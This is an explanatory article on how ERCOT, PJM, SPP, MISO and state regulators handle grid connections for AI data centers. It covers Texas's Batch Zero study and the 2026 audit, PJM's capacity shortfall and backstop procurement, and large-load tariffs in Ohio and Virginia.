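# How Texas, PJM and other US grid operators connect AI data centers

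## Texas: an isolated grid with no capacity market

The data centers that train and run AI models use electricity on the scale of heavy industry. A developer may request several hundred megawatts for one campus, and the largest proposals exceed a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). In the hours of highest demand, 75 megawatts can supply 18,750 Texas homes, according to a June explainer by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2026). Before a load this large can connect, engineers have to work out whether the existing lines can carry it, and new lines may have to be built, so when a data center can start operating depends partly on which grid it joins.

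ERCOT is a grid operator. It balances supply and demand from moment to moment and runs the wholesale market where power plants sell electricity. As with most grid operators, separate utilities own the wires. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, a state agency, regulates both the utilities and ERCOT. Developers have long regarded Texas as the quickest large US grid to join. That reputation mostly predates 2026, when the state replaced its process for connecting big customers and then stopped approving large data centers during an audit.

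### Plants, customers and what the market pays for

Interconnection means the studies, agreements and construction required before a power plant or a customer connects to the grid, and the process differs between the two. If the lines around a new plant are full, the operator can order it to produce less, which engineers call curtailment, and plants elsewhere make up the difference. The plant's owner loses some sales, but no customer loses power. A new customer adds demand, so engineers must show that the grid can serve it in the worst hours with a major line or transformer out of service. If it can't, the options are to build more, wait, or accept that some customers will lose power in a bad hour.

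Wholesale markets also differ in what they pay plants for. Texas has an energy-only market, in which plants earn money from the electricity they sell and the operating reserves they hold ready, but not for committing years ahead to be available. Investors in Texas therefore build when they expect future power prices to repay them. In a capacity market, plants are also paid for that commitment, at a price set by auction, and customers pay for it even in mild years when they turn out not to need it.

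### A grid that stays inside one state

ERCOT is exempt from most federal rate regulation because its main network does not cross the state line. The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over wholesale sales and transmission in interstate commerce. A few direct-current ties, with a combined capacity of roughly 1,200 megawatts, connect ERCOT to the eastern US grid and to Mexico, but federal orders let the interstate ties operate without bringing the rest of the system under FERC's control of rates. ERCOT must still meet national reliability standards, and the planning rules that ERCOT (2026) published in July require every large connection to comply with those standards.

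One result is that Texas can rewrite its rules quickly. On 10 February 2026, ERCOT's vice president for interconnection told its board that staff planned to study large customers in a batch instead of one at a time (Billo 2026, *ERCOT Large Load Batch Study Update*). The board adopted the new rules on 2 June, and the state commission approved them on 18 June. An operator under FERC must win federal approval for such changes, often over the objections of some of the states it serves. But Texas can also close off access to its grid in a day, as developers found in August.

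The other result is that Texas can import very little in a shortage. The ties could cover about 1.4 percent of its record peak demand, which was 85,508 megawatts in August 2023. During the winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT had to order utilities to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, and imports could have replaced only a small part of that even with every tie running at its limit. A data center in Texas therefore relies almost entirely on plants in Texas, so it matters a good deal how fast those plants can connect.

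### Connect and manage, a rule for power plants

A developer who wants to connect a power plant to the ERCOT grid files a request, and ERCOT screens it. The local transmission company then studies the plant's effects in more detail, mostly on nearby lines and substations. The developer signs an agreement, puts up money for the connection, and builds. Once the plant passes its tests, it can start selling power, even if lines farther away cannot always carry its full output. In congested hours, ERCOT's dispatch system lowers the plant's output. This practice is called connect and manage.

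Operators with capacity markets have generally required more before giving a plant full rights. A promise of capacity has little value if the power cannot reach customers at peak demand, so the operator tests whether the plant can deliver across the wider region. The test may show that distant equipment would be overloaded. The utility must then upgrade that equipment before the plant gets full rights, and the developer must help pay for the work. If one developer withdraws because of the cost, the operator may have to recalculate what the others owe.

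Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the national median time from a plant's request to commercial operation at about five years for plants that opened in 2023, up from less than two years for those that opened between 2000 and 2007. Developers in the early 2020s commonly quoted two to four years for Texas, a trade estimate rather than a measured median. Both figures predate the changes of 2026. Under the Texas approach, however, plant owners bear the risk that congestion will keep them from selling their output, and some wind and solar farms in the west of the state lose a good part of their potential sales this way.

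None of this gives a data center a faster connection. Connect and manage in ERCOT is a rule for plants, and it helps data centers only indirectly, by bringing new supply to the market sooner. (PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses the same phrase for a 2026 proposal about data centers, which is a different thing.)

ERCOT's energy-only market relies on scarcity pricing to encourage investors to build plants that may run only a few dozen hours a year. As reserves run low, the market rules push the price of power far above the cost of fuel, up to a cap. The commission cut that cap from $9,000 to $5,000 per megawatt-hour from January 2022, after prices stayed at the old cap for days during the 2021 storm. A 100-megawatt plant that runs for ten hours earns $5 million at the current cap, compared with $30,000 at an ordinary price of $30 per megawatt-hour.

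It is unclear whether high prices will attract enough power plants for the data-center boom. Investors commit to new plants after they see or expect a shortage, and a gas plant takes years to build. If large customers arrive faster than plants do, ERCOT will have no prepaid capacity to cover the gap. But a data center that pays wholesale prices has a strong reason to cut its own use when power costs a hundred times the usual amount.

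### How a surge of requests made the old studies obsolete

ERCOT treats any single site with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more as a large load. It handled these sites through an interim process from 25 March 2022 and through permanent rules from December 2025. Both required a separate study for each project. Under the ERCOT planning guide, the lead transmission company met with the parties and drafted a scope, and other affected utilities commented. The company then tested whether lines and transformers would overload, calculated fault currents at the substation, and simulated whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. ERCOT reviewed each report, normally within ten business days.

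Each study's starting model included nearby large loads only if they had finished their own studies and met the terms of their agreements. If a neighboring load did so a month later, the earlier study was out of date. This would have been a nuisance with a few requests a year, but with hundreds, ERCOT explained, each big addition could invalidate the results of projects farther along. The restudies cost money and delayed everyone.

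ERCOT had more than 233 gigawatts of large-load connection requests in December 2025, almost 300 percent more than at the end of 2024, Utility Dive reported. When the total first passed 200 gigawatts, 80 of the projects were each expected to use more than a gigawatt, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. ERCOT (2026) announced on 18 June 2026 that the total had reached 438 gigawatts, nearly 89 percent of it from data centers. That total was more than five times the state's record peak demand.

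These totals reflect how easy it was to join the queue more than they reflect future demand. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* explained that a company only had to fill out an information form to join. A developer unsure where to build could file in several places and wait to see which utility answered first.

### Senate Bill 6

Texas legislators had already tried to deal with duplicate and speculative requests through Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law covers customers that seek 75 megawatts or more at one site, and it allows the commission to set a lower threshold. These customers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they are pursuing a substantially similar request, inside or outside Texas, that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. The disclosures that ERCOT (2026) listed for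 the commission in August also cover permits, site work, backup generation and power purchases.

The law's other main provisions cover emergencies. Large loads that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders outages. In a serious shortage, once ERCOT has used the reserves and services available in the market, it can also require large sites with substantial backup generation to switch to their backup supply or reduce their use. Certain critical facilities are exempt. AI developers connecting in Texas are therefore no longer guaranteed uninterrupted power, though interruptions should be rare.

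Stricter terms apply to a data center that wants to share a site with an existing power plant, since the arrangement may take away supply that other customers depend on. Under a rule in the Texas Register (2026), ERCOT has 120 days to study such a proposal, and the commission then has 60 days to approve or deny it. The commission decided its first case on 24 July 2026. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* notes that, under the order, the capacity of the paired plant does not limit how much demand ERCOT can cut. For example, ERCOT can order a 300-megawatt data center beside a 200-megawatt plant to cut its demand by more than 200 megawatts. The restriction applies only to plants that existed before September 2025, so a data center that brings a new plant with it is exempt.

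A $100,000 fee is negligible in the budget of a gigawatt campus. Batch Zero brought much larger sums into the process a year later.

### Batch Zero

Batch Zero, which the commission approved on 18 June 2026, is ERCOT's first joint study of large loads. ERCOT models all the qualifying projects together, works out how much load the grid can serve each year from 2028 to 2032, and divides that amount among the projects. The rules sort requests into three classes.

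Base load keeps the capacity allocated to it in earlier studies. This class includes sites that are already running and projects far enough along to count on. A project that had not yet switched on needed a valid earlier study, control of its land and financial security for any grid upgrades it required. It also had to show commitment in one of two main ways. The first was to have ordered all equipment with a lead time of at least 18 months, told its utility to start building the connection and secured an end user for the power. The second was to have obtained local approvals and signed binding contracts for the buildings and the substation.

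Projects classed as studied load are not guaranteed any amount of power. They had completed part of the old process but did not meet the base-load tests. To qualify, they needed at least an option to buy or lease their land, and security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt. They also had to plan to start no earlier than 1 January 2028. Excluded projects must wait for a later batch. ERCOT expects to open applications for the next one, Batch 1, in summer 2027.

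In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas (2026), gave a Texas House committee a count of the queue as of 28 July.

| Preliminary status | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Out: no technical model by 10 July | 47 | 20 |
| Out: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

About 205 gigawatts were eligible. In a letter a week later, Abbott put the whole queue at about 474 gigawatts. The rows above add up to about 498, so the two totals must come from somewhat different counts. By either total, more than half the requested power dropped out once ERCOT asked for a study and a computer model of the site. The eligible projects still add up to 2.4 times Texas's record demand, but eligibility guarantees a project only a place in the study.

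The yearly allocation follows a few fixed rules. A project's amount may not fall from one year to the next; if a later year can support less, ERCOT lowers the earlier years to match. For most projects, any year that comes out below 100 megawatts becomes zero, along with every year before it. Take an invented project that asks for 500 megawatts from 2028:

| Megawatts | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
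|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid could serve | 80 | 200 | 150 | 300 | 500 |
| Project receives | 0 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 500 |

The weaker result for 2030 lowers the 2029 figure to 150 megawatts, and the 2028 figure falls from 80 megawatts to zero. This rounding is severe for an AI company in a hurry, since a small early block of power might have been very valuable.

A customer can run a larger load on the same lines in two ways. The first is to let ERCOT reduce its consumption when local lines are full. In 2030, the hypothetical project could draw up to its full 500 megawatts whenever the lines had room, and ERCOT could order it down to 150. The second is to build its own generation. ERCOT calculates how much the site could safely take from the grid with its generators off, then adds the generators' capacity. With 300 megawatts on site, the same project could run at 450, as long as losing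 all its generators at once would not destabilize the grid.

Under the approved rules, ERCOT must deliver the results by 9 April 2027. Developers then have until about June to commit money and prove they control their sites, and a final transmission plan should follow in the fall.

### The audit of August 2026

On 3 August, six weeks after the approval, Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to verify and audit every data center in the process before any more could move forward. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) shows that the demands went well beyond engineering, listing tax incentives, sources of power, water use, noise, effects on neighbors, and ownership. Abbott said projects that fail to comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid."

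ERCOT had planned to check the developers' sworn statements after sorting projects into classes, while the study went ahead. The order required it to check them first. ERCOT paused the study the same day and dropped its plan to announce the classes on 7 August. It also stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. ERCOT told the commission on 20 August that 17 sites due to start by the end of 2026 had cleared every step except this approval. Their developers expect the sites' combined peak demand to reach 6,608 megawatts over five years.

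Under the order, ERCOT could still approve other large customers, such as factories, and sites under 75 megawatts kept connecting through their local utilities. The commission also let ERCOT include likely base-load projects in its quarterly stability checks, which a site must complete before it can switch on. Without that permission, six projects with target dates in early 2027 would have missed them because they lacked a formal classification. Gibson Dunn's lawyers concluded that the order "is not a moratorium on data center development." That is a fair description of the law, but it makes little practical difference to a company with a finished building and no power.

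The audit has two parts. The first checks whether large projects meet the Batch Zero criteria. ERCOT expected it to cover 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The second gathers the information on water, subsidies and neighbors, and includes data centers and cryptocurrency mines as small as 25 megawatts. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 sites between 25 and 75 megawatts. By mid-September the survey had grown to more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), probably because it included these smaller sites.

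On 6 August, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported a warning from the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion. Nobody had then said how long the audit would last. Two weeks later, ERCOT set a target of 10 December 2026 for filing both reports, ahead of a commission meeting on 17 December. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* noted that no large data center would get approval until after the November elections.

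ERCOT told the commission it would issue provisional classes by 31 August but sent them out on 3 September, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). The classes remain conditional on the audit and on developers fixing their technical data. The second condition matters because only about 18 percent of the first 290 computer models ERCOT reviewed were acceptable as submitted.

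In August ERCOT kept the 9 April 2027 deadline for the study results. It told the commission that it did not yet know how much the delay would affect the work and that it would ask for more time if needed.

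## PJM: a capacity shortfall and a disputed plan to curtail data centers

PJM runs the grid and wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its region has 67 million people and includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In an August filing with FERC, PJM (2026) cited a forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers.

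PJM has no established authority to turn a large customer away. Local utilities connect data centers under state rules, and PJM has to plan for the resulting demand. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, asked FERC to rule that PJM could deny service to large loads it could not serve reliably. FERC rejected the request on 23 March 2026 (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026). Data centers can therefore keep connecting while the region runs short of power plants. Most of PJM's disputes in 2026 were about who should pay for new plants and who should lose power first if there isn't enough.

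### How a forecast becomes a price

PJM buys capacity for a year that runs from June to May. It is supposed to hold the main auction three years ahead, but delays have cut the lead time to less than two years. PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand that includes the large loads utilities expect. It multiplies the forecast by a factor that allows for reserves, then subtracts the share belonging to utilities that provide their own capacity outside the auction. The result is the reliability requirement, which PJM sets so that a shortage of power plants should force outages on about one day in ten years.

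Plant owners then offer capacity at a price. PJM credits each plant only with the output it expects when supply is tight, so a solar farm counts for much less than its maximum output. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until supply meets a demand curve that sets a higher price per megawatt the further capacity falls short of the requirement. It pays every accepted plant, old or new, the price at that point, up to a cap.

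The companies that supply retail customers pay for capacity, mostly in proportion to their customers' use at peak times, and pass the cost on. A home that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would account for about $2.60 a month at the 2024/25 price and about $30 a month at the latest one, before reserves and adjustments. Actual bills vary by state. Where a regulated utility owns its plants, the plants' auction income can offset much of what its customers pay.

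A data center that plans to open in 2028 counts as demand in an auction held in 2026. If it opens late or never opens, everyone still pays the price that the forecast helped to set. That price applies to all the capacity PJM buys, not only the extra megawatts, so the effect can be large. At the volume of the latest auction, each additional $10 per megawatt-day costs customers about $505 million a year.

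| Year of delivery | Auction held | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | June–July 2026 | $325 (cap) | $16.4 billion |

Plant retirements, higher demand forecasts and a stricter method of crediting plants all contributed to the ninefold price jump for 2025/26. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, then negotiated a temporary cap and floor with PJM. PJM calculated that without the cap, the price for 2027/28 would have been about $530. In April 2026, FERC agreed to extend the limits. *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) describes the extension as a way to steady prices while PJM redesigns its market.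 With the limits in place, however, investors can no longer see how much the market would pay for a new plant.

In the auction that closed on 7 July 2026, PJM secured 138,318 megawatts of capacity, 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. It had fallen short for the first time in December 2025, by 6,623 megawatts. The requirement includes a reserve for plant failures and extreme weather, so PJM will enter the year the auction covers with a smaller reserve. The shortfall of almost 5 percent does not mean that 5 percent of customers will lose power.

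### How much of the bill is due to data centers

In January 2026, Monitoring Analytics attributed to data centers $6.5 billion, or 40 percent, of the December auction's cost and $23.1 billion, or 49 percent, of the combined cost of the last three auctions. The monitor calculated these figures by rerunning each auction without data-center demand, keeping plants' offers unchanged, and comparing the resulting total with the actual cost.

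This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of demand on a single auction, but it does not show what would have happened without data centers. Prices would have been lower for years, and more old plants might have closed. The monitor also attributed billions of dollars of the 2025/26 cost to other causes, such as the new crediting method. These shares overlap because, when supply is tight, removing any one of several pressures brings the price down sharply. The cap, however, limits how far data centers can push up the measured cost, so the 40 percent probably understates how much they would have raised the price without a cap.

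### A year of capacity or a day of scarcity

At $325 per megawatt-day, a data center that draws a steady 1,000 megawatts would pay about $119 million a year for capacity in PJM (1,000 × 325 × 365), before reserves and adjustments. In Texas it would pay no capacity charge, but it would be exposed to scarcity pricing. If it bought all its power on the wholesale market at the cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour, it would spend $5 million an hour, so about 24 hours at the cap would cost as much as a year of capacity in PJM.

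Texas may have no such hours in a mild year, but four straight days at the cap would cost this customer $480 million. Few large buyers would accept that risk, so most sign contracts that fix the price of much of their power. Sellers charge for taking on the risk, which means buyers pay part of the cost of scarcity even in ordinary years.

The comparison also assumes that the data center never reduces its use. If it cut its demand in half during those 24 hours in Texas, it would save about $60 million. It could also save money in PJM, because utilities generally base a customer's capacity charge on its use during a few peak hours of the previous summer. Both totals leave out the cost of power in normal hours and the charges for using the wires.

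A gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, so $119 million a year is unlikely to determine where a company builds. A delay of several months could easily cost the company more.

### The board's plan of January 2026

PJM's board responded to the first shortfall on 16 January 2026. In its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the board rejected any limit on new large loads and any separate queue for them. It told staff to arrange a special purchase of new capacity, known as the backstop procurement, and encouraged data centers to bring their own new generation. Data centers that did not would be the first to cut their electricity use in a shortage. On the same day, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states published principles that also called for a backstop.

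The board attributed the shortage to the auction committing to a price for only one year, while a power plant needs decades to earn back its cost. Many developers had signed connection agreements but were not moving quickly to construction, even at record prices. If the board is right, raising the price cap would bring in fewer plants than one might expect, and long contracts would be more effective.

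PJM created a faster connection process for large new power plants to help data centers that bring supply. It accepts up to ten requests a year, and FERC approved it in June. Technology companies began signing the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, promising to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need and to pay its full cost. By July, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that had signed. The pledge is voluntary, and companies that sign it still have to find plants that can be running in time.

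### The backstop procurement

PJM's existing rules allowed a backstop only after three auctions in a row had failed to secure enough capacity, and the board did not want to wait for a third. It also rejected a rival plan that would have let buyers choose how much capacity to sign up for, which more than two-thirds of PJM's members, weighted by sector, had supported. The board's second decision, the *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (27 July 2026), explains that voluntary subscriptions could not guarantee enough capacity to close the gap.

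The plan that PJM filed on 31 July set a target of 6,831 megawatts, the full shortfall from that month. PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, 70 percent above the auction cap. Buying the full amount at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year. PJM would reduce the target by any new capacity that data centers or their suppliers had arranged privately.

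Deciding who would pay was hard because PJM can bill the companies that supply electricity but not individual data centers, since states control retail rates. In *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, Howland (2026) reported that PJM acknowledged the plan depended on states to protect other customers. Without that protection, a supplier could spread the cost of a 15-year contract across all the households it serves.

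FERC ruled on 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, and the ruling left PJM unable to buy anything in 2026. PJM said FERC "largely accepted" the plan and suspended it for five months to settle certain issues. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power*, called it a partial approval and identified cost allocation as the main concern.

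PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. Bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027, with results on 10 May, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). The price limit and contract length would not change. PJM would now divide the cost based on growth in large loads between the summer of 2026 and the 2028/29 forecast, so areas with little growth should pay little. Suppliers would have to post credit and keep paying even if they left PJM.

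PJM will also recalculate the target. Utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). That would cut the target by more than 90 percent within four months of the auction.

If Jefferies is right, most of the gap that PJM set out to fill came from data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028/29. Customers will still pay the July price for that year, though the price might have stayed near the cap anyway, because even the lower forecasts would leave PJM slightly short of capacity. The new billing method may also affect the forecasts, because when a utility reports growth, its area now bears a share of the backstop's cost. This discourages speculative forecasts but could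 also lead utilities to report too little growth.

### Connect and manage for data centers

A backstop contract signed in 2027 may not produce a working plant for years. To cover the gap, PJM proposed "connect and manage" for loads, which it filed on 13 August as the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM changed the name partly because the plan dealt with what happens to already connected data centers when there is too little power, not with physical connection.

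The plan applied to sites of 50 megawatts or more that start up after 1 June 2027, and to expansions that take a smaller site past that size. A data center could keep full service by arranging enough new capacity or receiving a share of the backstop. Any uncovered demand could be curtailed in years when the auction had fallen short. For example, a 600-megawatt site with 400 megawatts of credited new capacity would have 200 megawatts at risk.

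Curtailment would begin only when PJM expected too little supply to maintain its reserves or keep the grid stable. PJM would tell each local utility how many megawatts to cut, up to the uncovered demand of the new large loads in its area. The utility would choose the customers under a plan its state had approved. These cuts would come before PJM called on the businesses it already pays to reduce their use in emergencies. Data centers could run their backup generators. FERC would set a compensation rate, but states would decide who paid it and whether data centers received it.

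PJM argued that new data centers could connect without waiting for new power plants, while current customers kept their existing reliability. It expected curtailments to be rare and short. It also argued that new large loads were a distinct class, because they had caused the shortfall and could avoid curtailment by bringing their own supply.

Data-center companies fought a similar, mandatory proposal in 2025. Their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, argued that PJM had no authority to impose it and that the proposal discriminated against one kind of customer. The second objection has some force, because under the 2026 plan a data center that opened in May 2027 would keep full service without bringing any supply, while an identical one that opened in July could lose power first, even though both add the same demand at the peak.

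States had their own reason to object, since they regulate retail service, including the order in which a utility cuts off its customers. PJM replied that it would set only the number of megawatts to curtail and let utilities and states choose the customers. But states would have had less freedom than this division of roles suggests, because the number was based on demand from new large loads, and utilities would have had to run the program and apply a federal compensation rate.

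FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, including the interim service and the bring-your-own-capacity rules. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reported that only two small pieces survived. PJM can still order utilities to cut demand in an emergency, but new data centers will not automatically be cut off first. States and utilities can still write such terms themselves.

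FERC's decision also makes it unclear how PJM will count data centers in future auctions. In January, PJM's board wanted to keep new large loads in the auction's demand. It reasoned that the price would probably hit the cap either way, and that excluding these loads would let them avoid capacity costs at other customers' expense. In July, the board decided instead to exclude them from 2029/30 onward unless they brought their own supply, so that they could not raise prices for everyone else. PJM told FERC that this exclusion depended on the bring-your-own-capacity rules, which FERC then rejected.

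PJM had scheduled the 2029/30 auction for December 2026, and as of 5 December there was no price for 2029/30. ElectronEconomics (2026) noted that under the original timetable, bidders would have known the backstop results by 2 December, before the auction opened. Those results are now due in May 2027, so if the auction were held on schedule, plant owners would have to bid without knowing how much capacity PJM was about to buy under long contracts.

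### Data centers beside power plants

FERC has been more receptive to interruptible service that customers choose. On 18 December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear terms for co-location, in which a data center sits beside a power plant and draws much of its electricity directly from it. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) required PJM to offer these sites several kinds of grid service, so that they would not all have to buy full service for their entire demand.

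A site that wants full service can start with an interim version, which PJM can interrupt until the necessary grid upgrades are finished. This could save a developer a lot of time, since a large data center would otherwise probably have to wait for every upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A site can also buy firm service for a fixed amount below its total demand, or take non-firm service, which is available only when the lines have room and there is no emergency. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that non-firm service carries no charge for generation capacity because PJM does not have to secure plants to support it.

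Suppose a 500-megawatt data center beside a power plant buys 100 megawatts of firm service. At $325 per megawatt-day, its capacity charge is about $12 million a year, compared with $59 million for the full 500. If the plant fails, automatic equipment must hold the site's draw from the grid to 100 megawatts, and the data center has to cover the other 400 with backup power or shut down computers.

As in Texas, such a deal can take supply away from other customers if the plant already exists.

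In June 2026, FERC set rates and terms for the new services and gave other large customers with on-site generation an alternative to full service. It also rejected part of PJM's proposed rules and ordered further changes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

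## Other regions: faster studies, long contracts and federal orders

Outside Texas, grid operators have mostly worked on speeding up slow studies, while state commissions have mostly worked on limiting requests from companies that may never build. The commissions do this mainly through the terms on which utilities sell power. A data center in Ohio or Virginia has to deal with both sets of changes, since its utility sets the terms of its bill and PJM runs the regional power market.

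### Faster studies on the Great Plains and in the Midwest

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid in much of the Great Plains. Requests there from sites of more than 100 megawatts peaked at nearly 11 gigawatts in 2022 and fell to about 6 gigawatts in 2024. SPP told FERC that it may have been losing customers because it could not study them quickly enough. It proposed a faster process, whose terms appear in FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026), issued on 14 January.

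The process covers new or expanded sites of at least 50 megawatts, or 10 megawatts on lines of 69 kilovolts or less. The utility or other company that buys transmission service for the site pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. Once SPP has the money, the data and a signed agreement, it has 90 days to check for overloads and dangerous fault currents. If it finds a weakness, it also simulates very fast electrical disturbances, which requires a further $200,000 deposit. If SPP misses the deadline, it has to give the customer a new estimate.

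A site that connects this way must let the transmission operator disconnect it remotely. It also must not change its demand by more than 20 megawatts a minute unless told to, so a 600-megawatt campus would need half an hour to go from idle to full power. That limit could be awkward for AI training, where thousands of chips start and stop together.

Developers can also ask SPP to fast-track a power plant for the site, usually no more than two substations away. SPP promises that study in 90 days as well. Application checks, negotiation and signing bring the total to about six months, but the plant may start running as late as five years after its developer signs the study agreement. Its connection agreement doesn't include the right to deliver power to the data center, so someone has to arrange transmission service separately. The agreement expires after five years of operation. By then, the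 plant needs to have obtained a connection through the ordinary queue.

The 90-day promise therefore covers only the engineering studies. A developer with a finished study may still wait years for a power line, a transformer or a power plant.

SPP has a second product, a conditional service, that addresses part of this wait by letting a site start before all the transmission it needs is in place. In exchange, the site accepts curtailment when the grid runs short. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) dates the service to June 2026. SPP advises that generation at the same location would make curtailment less likely.

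There are few results so far. In August, SPP (2026) reported 11 requests in Missouri, totaling 3,871 megawatts, to the state's regulators. Two of them, for 568 megawatts, had reached a service agreement, five were in study, and four, with two-thirds of the megawatts, were pending or only potential. A service agreement does not mean that a site is drawing power, and Missouri is a small part of SPP, so it is too early to tell how much time the process saves.

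The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), whose grid stretches from Minnesota to Louisiana, began by speeding up its studies of new power plants. FERC approved the program, called the Expedited Resource Addition Study, in July 2025, two months after rejecting an earlier version. It can take up to 68 plants before it closes in August 2027. A state or local regulator must confirm that each plant meets a real need, and MISO aims to complete each study in about 90 days. Because the program does not connect data centers, it imposes no curtailment on them, and it helps them only if the plants get built.

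MISO has since proposed a separate process that does cover data centers. Howland (2026) reported in October, in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*, that the process would take 120 days. It would study loads above 200 megawatts together with new generation in the same zone, which is usually a single state.

All these promised times warrant some caution. Advanced Energy United, a trade group for clean-energy companies, reviewed the operators' reforms for connecting power plants in June 2026. It found "significant progress" but no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*.

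### Minimum bills in Ohio and Virginia

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers around Columbus because its transmission lines were running out of capacity. Requests eventually reached about 30 gigawatts. The utility could not tell which developers were serious, and because it recovers the cost of a substation from all its customers over decades, a wrong guess would be expensive.

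Ohio's utility commission approved a large-load tariff for data centers in July 2025. Virginia's commission approved a new rate class for Dominion Energy's largest customers in November 2025.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | New data centers above 25 megawatts | Customers of 25 megawatts or more with steady, high use |
| Contract | Up to 12 years, including up to 4 years to ramp up | 14 years |
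| Minimum payment | 85 percent of contracted demand | 85 percent for wires, 60 percent for generation |
| In force | July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

Developers with weak credit must also post collateral, so the utility can collect if the company behind a project fails. In Ohio, a customer that cancels owes an exit fee.

Suppose a data center signs up for 200 megawatts from AEP Ohio but never uses more than 100. The utility bills it as though it had used 170. At a hypothetical price of $10 per kilowatt a month for the wires, the data center pays $1.7 million a month instead of $1 million. If it never opened, it would owe about $163 million over eight years at the full minimum, plus smaller amounts during the ramp-up, unless it paid to leave early. These charges give a developer that filed the same request with four utilities a reason not to sign all four contracts.

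AEP Ohio's requests fell by more than half, to about 13 gigawatts, within a few months of the tariff. ERCOT's queue shrank by a similar proportion when ERCOT asked for studies and computer models. Some of the 17 gigawatts that dropped out in Ohio may have been real projects whose developers moved to utilities with easier terms or decided to generate their own power. Dominion's rate class has no results yet because it has not taken effect.

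Ohio's official consumer advocate supported the tariff, arguing that households should not pay for lines built for a customer that uses half the power it requested or leaves after three years. Data-center companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, proposed looser terms and objected that the tariff singled out their industry. A factory with the same demand would need the same substation and could also leave it underused.

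I think that objection is hard to answer on principle, but Virginia largely avoids it by defining the class by size and pattern of use.

 Data centers are still nearly the only customers that fit the definition.

Neither tariff removes all the risk. Dominion owns power plants, and its 60 percent minimum for generation leaves other customers exposed if a data center uses much less than that. Collateral requirements are also a greater burden for small developers than for the big technology companies, which have strong credit.

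Both utilities are in PJM. Their tariffs set what a data center owes its utility for wires and, in Dominion's case, power plants, but PJM still runs the capacity auction. An Ohio data center that pays its minimum bill every month can therefore still raise the capacity price for households in New Jersey. The tariffs affect that price indirectly, because a utility that has removed speculative requests should send PJM a lower demand forecast.

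### Georgia Power and planning without a regional market

Most of the Southeast has no organized wholesale market. Georgia Power owns plants and wires and sells electricity directly to customers, under the supervision of an elected state commission. A data center there negotiates with one company about its connection, its supply and its price. (It has some bargaining power, because Georgia lets large new customers choose their utility once, and electric cooperatives compete for them.)

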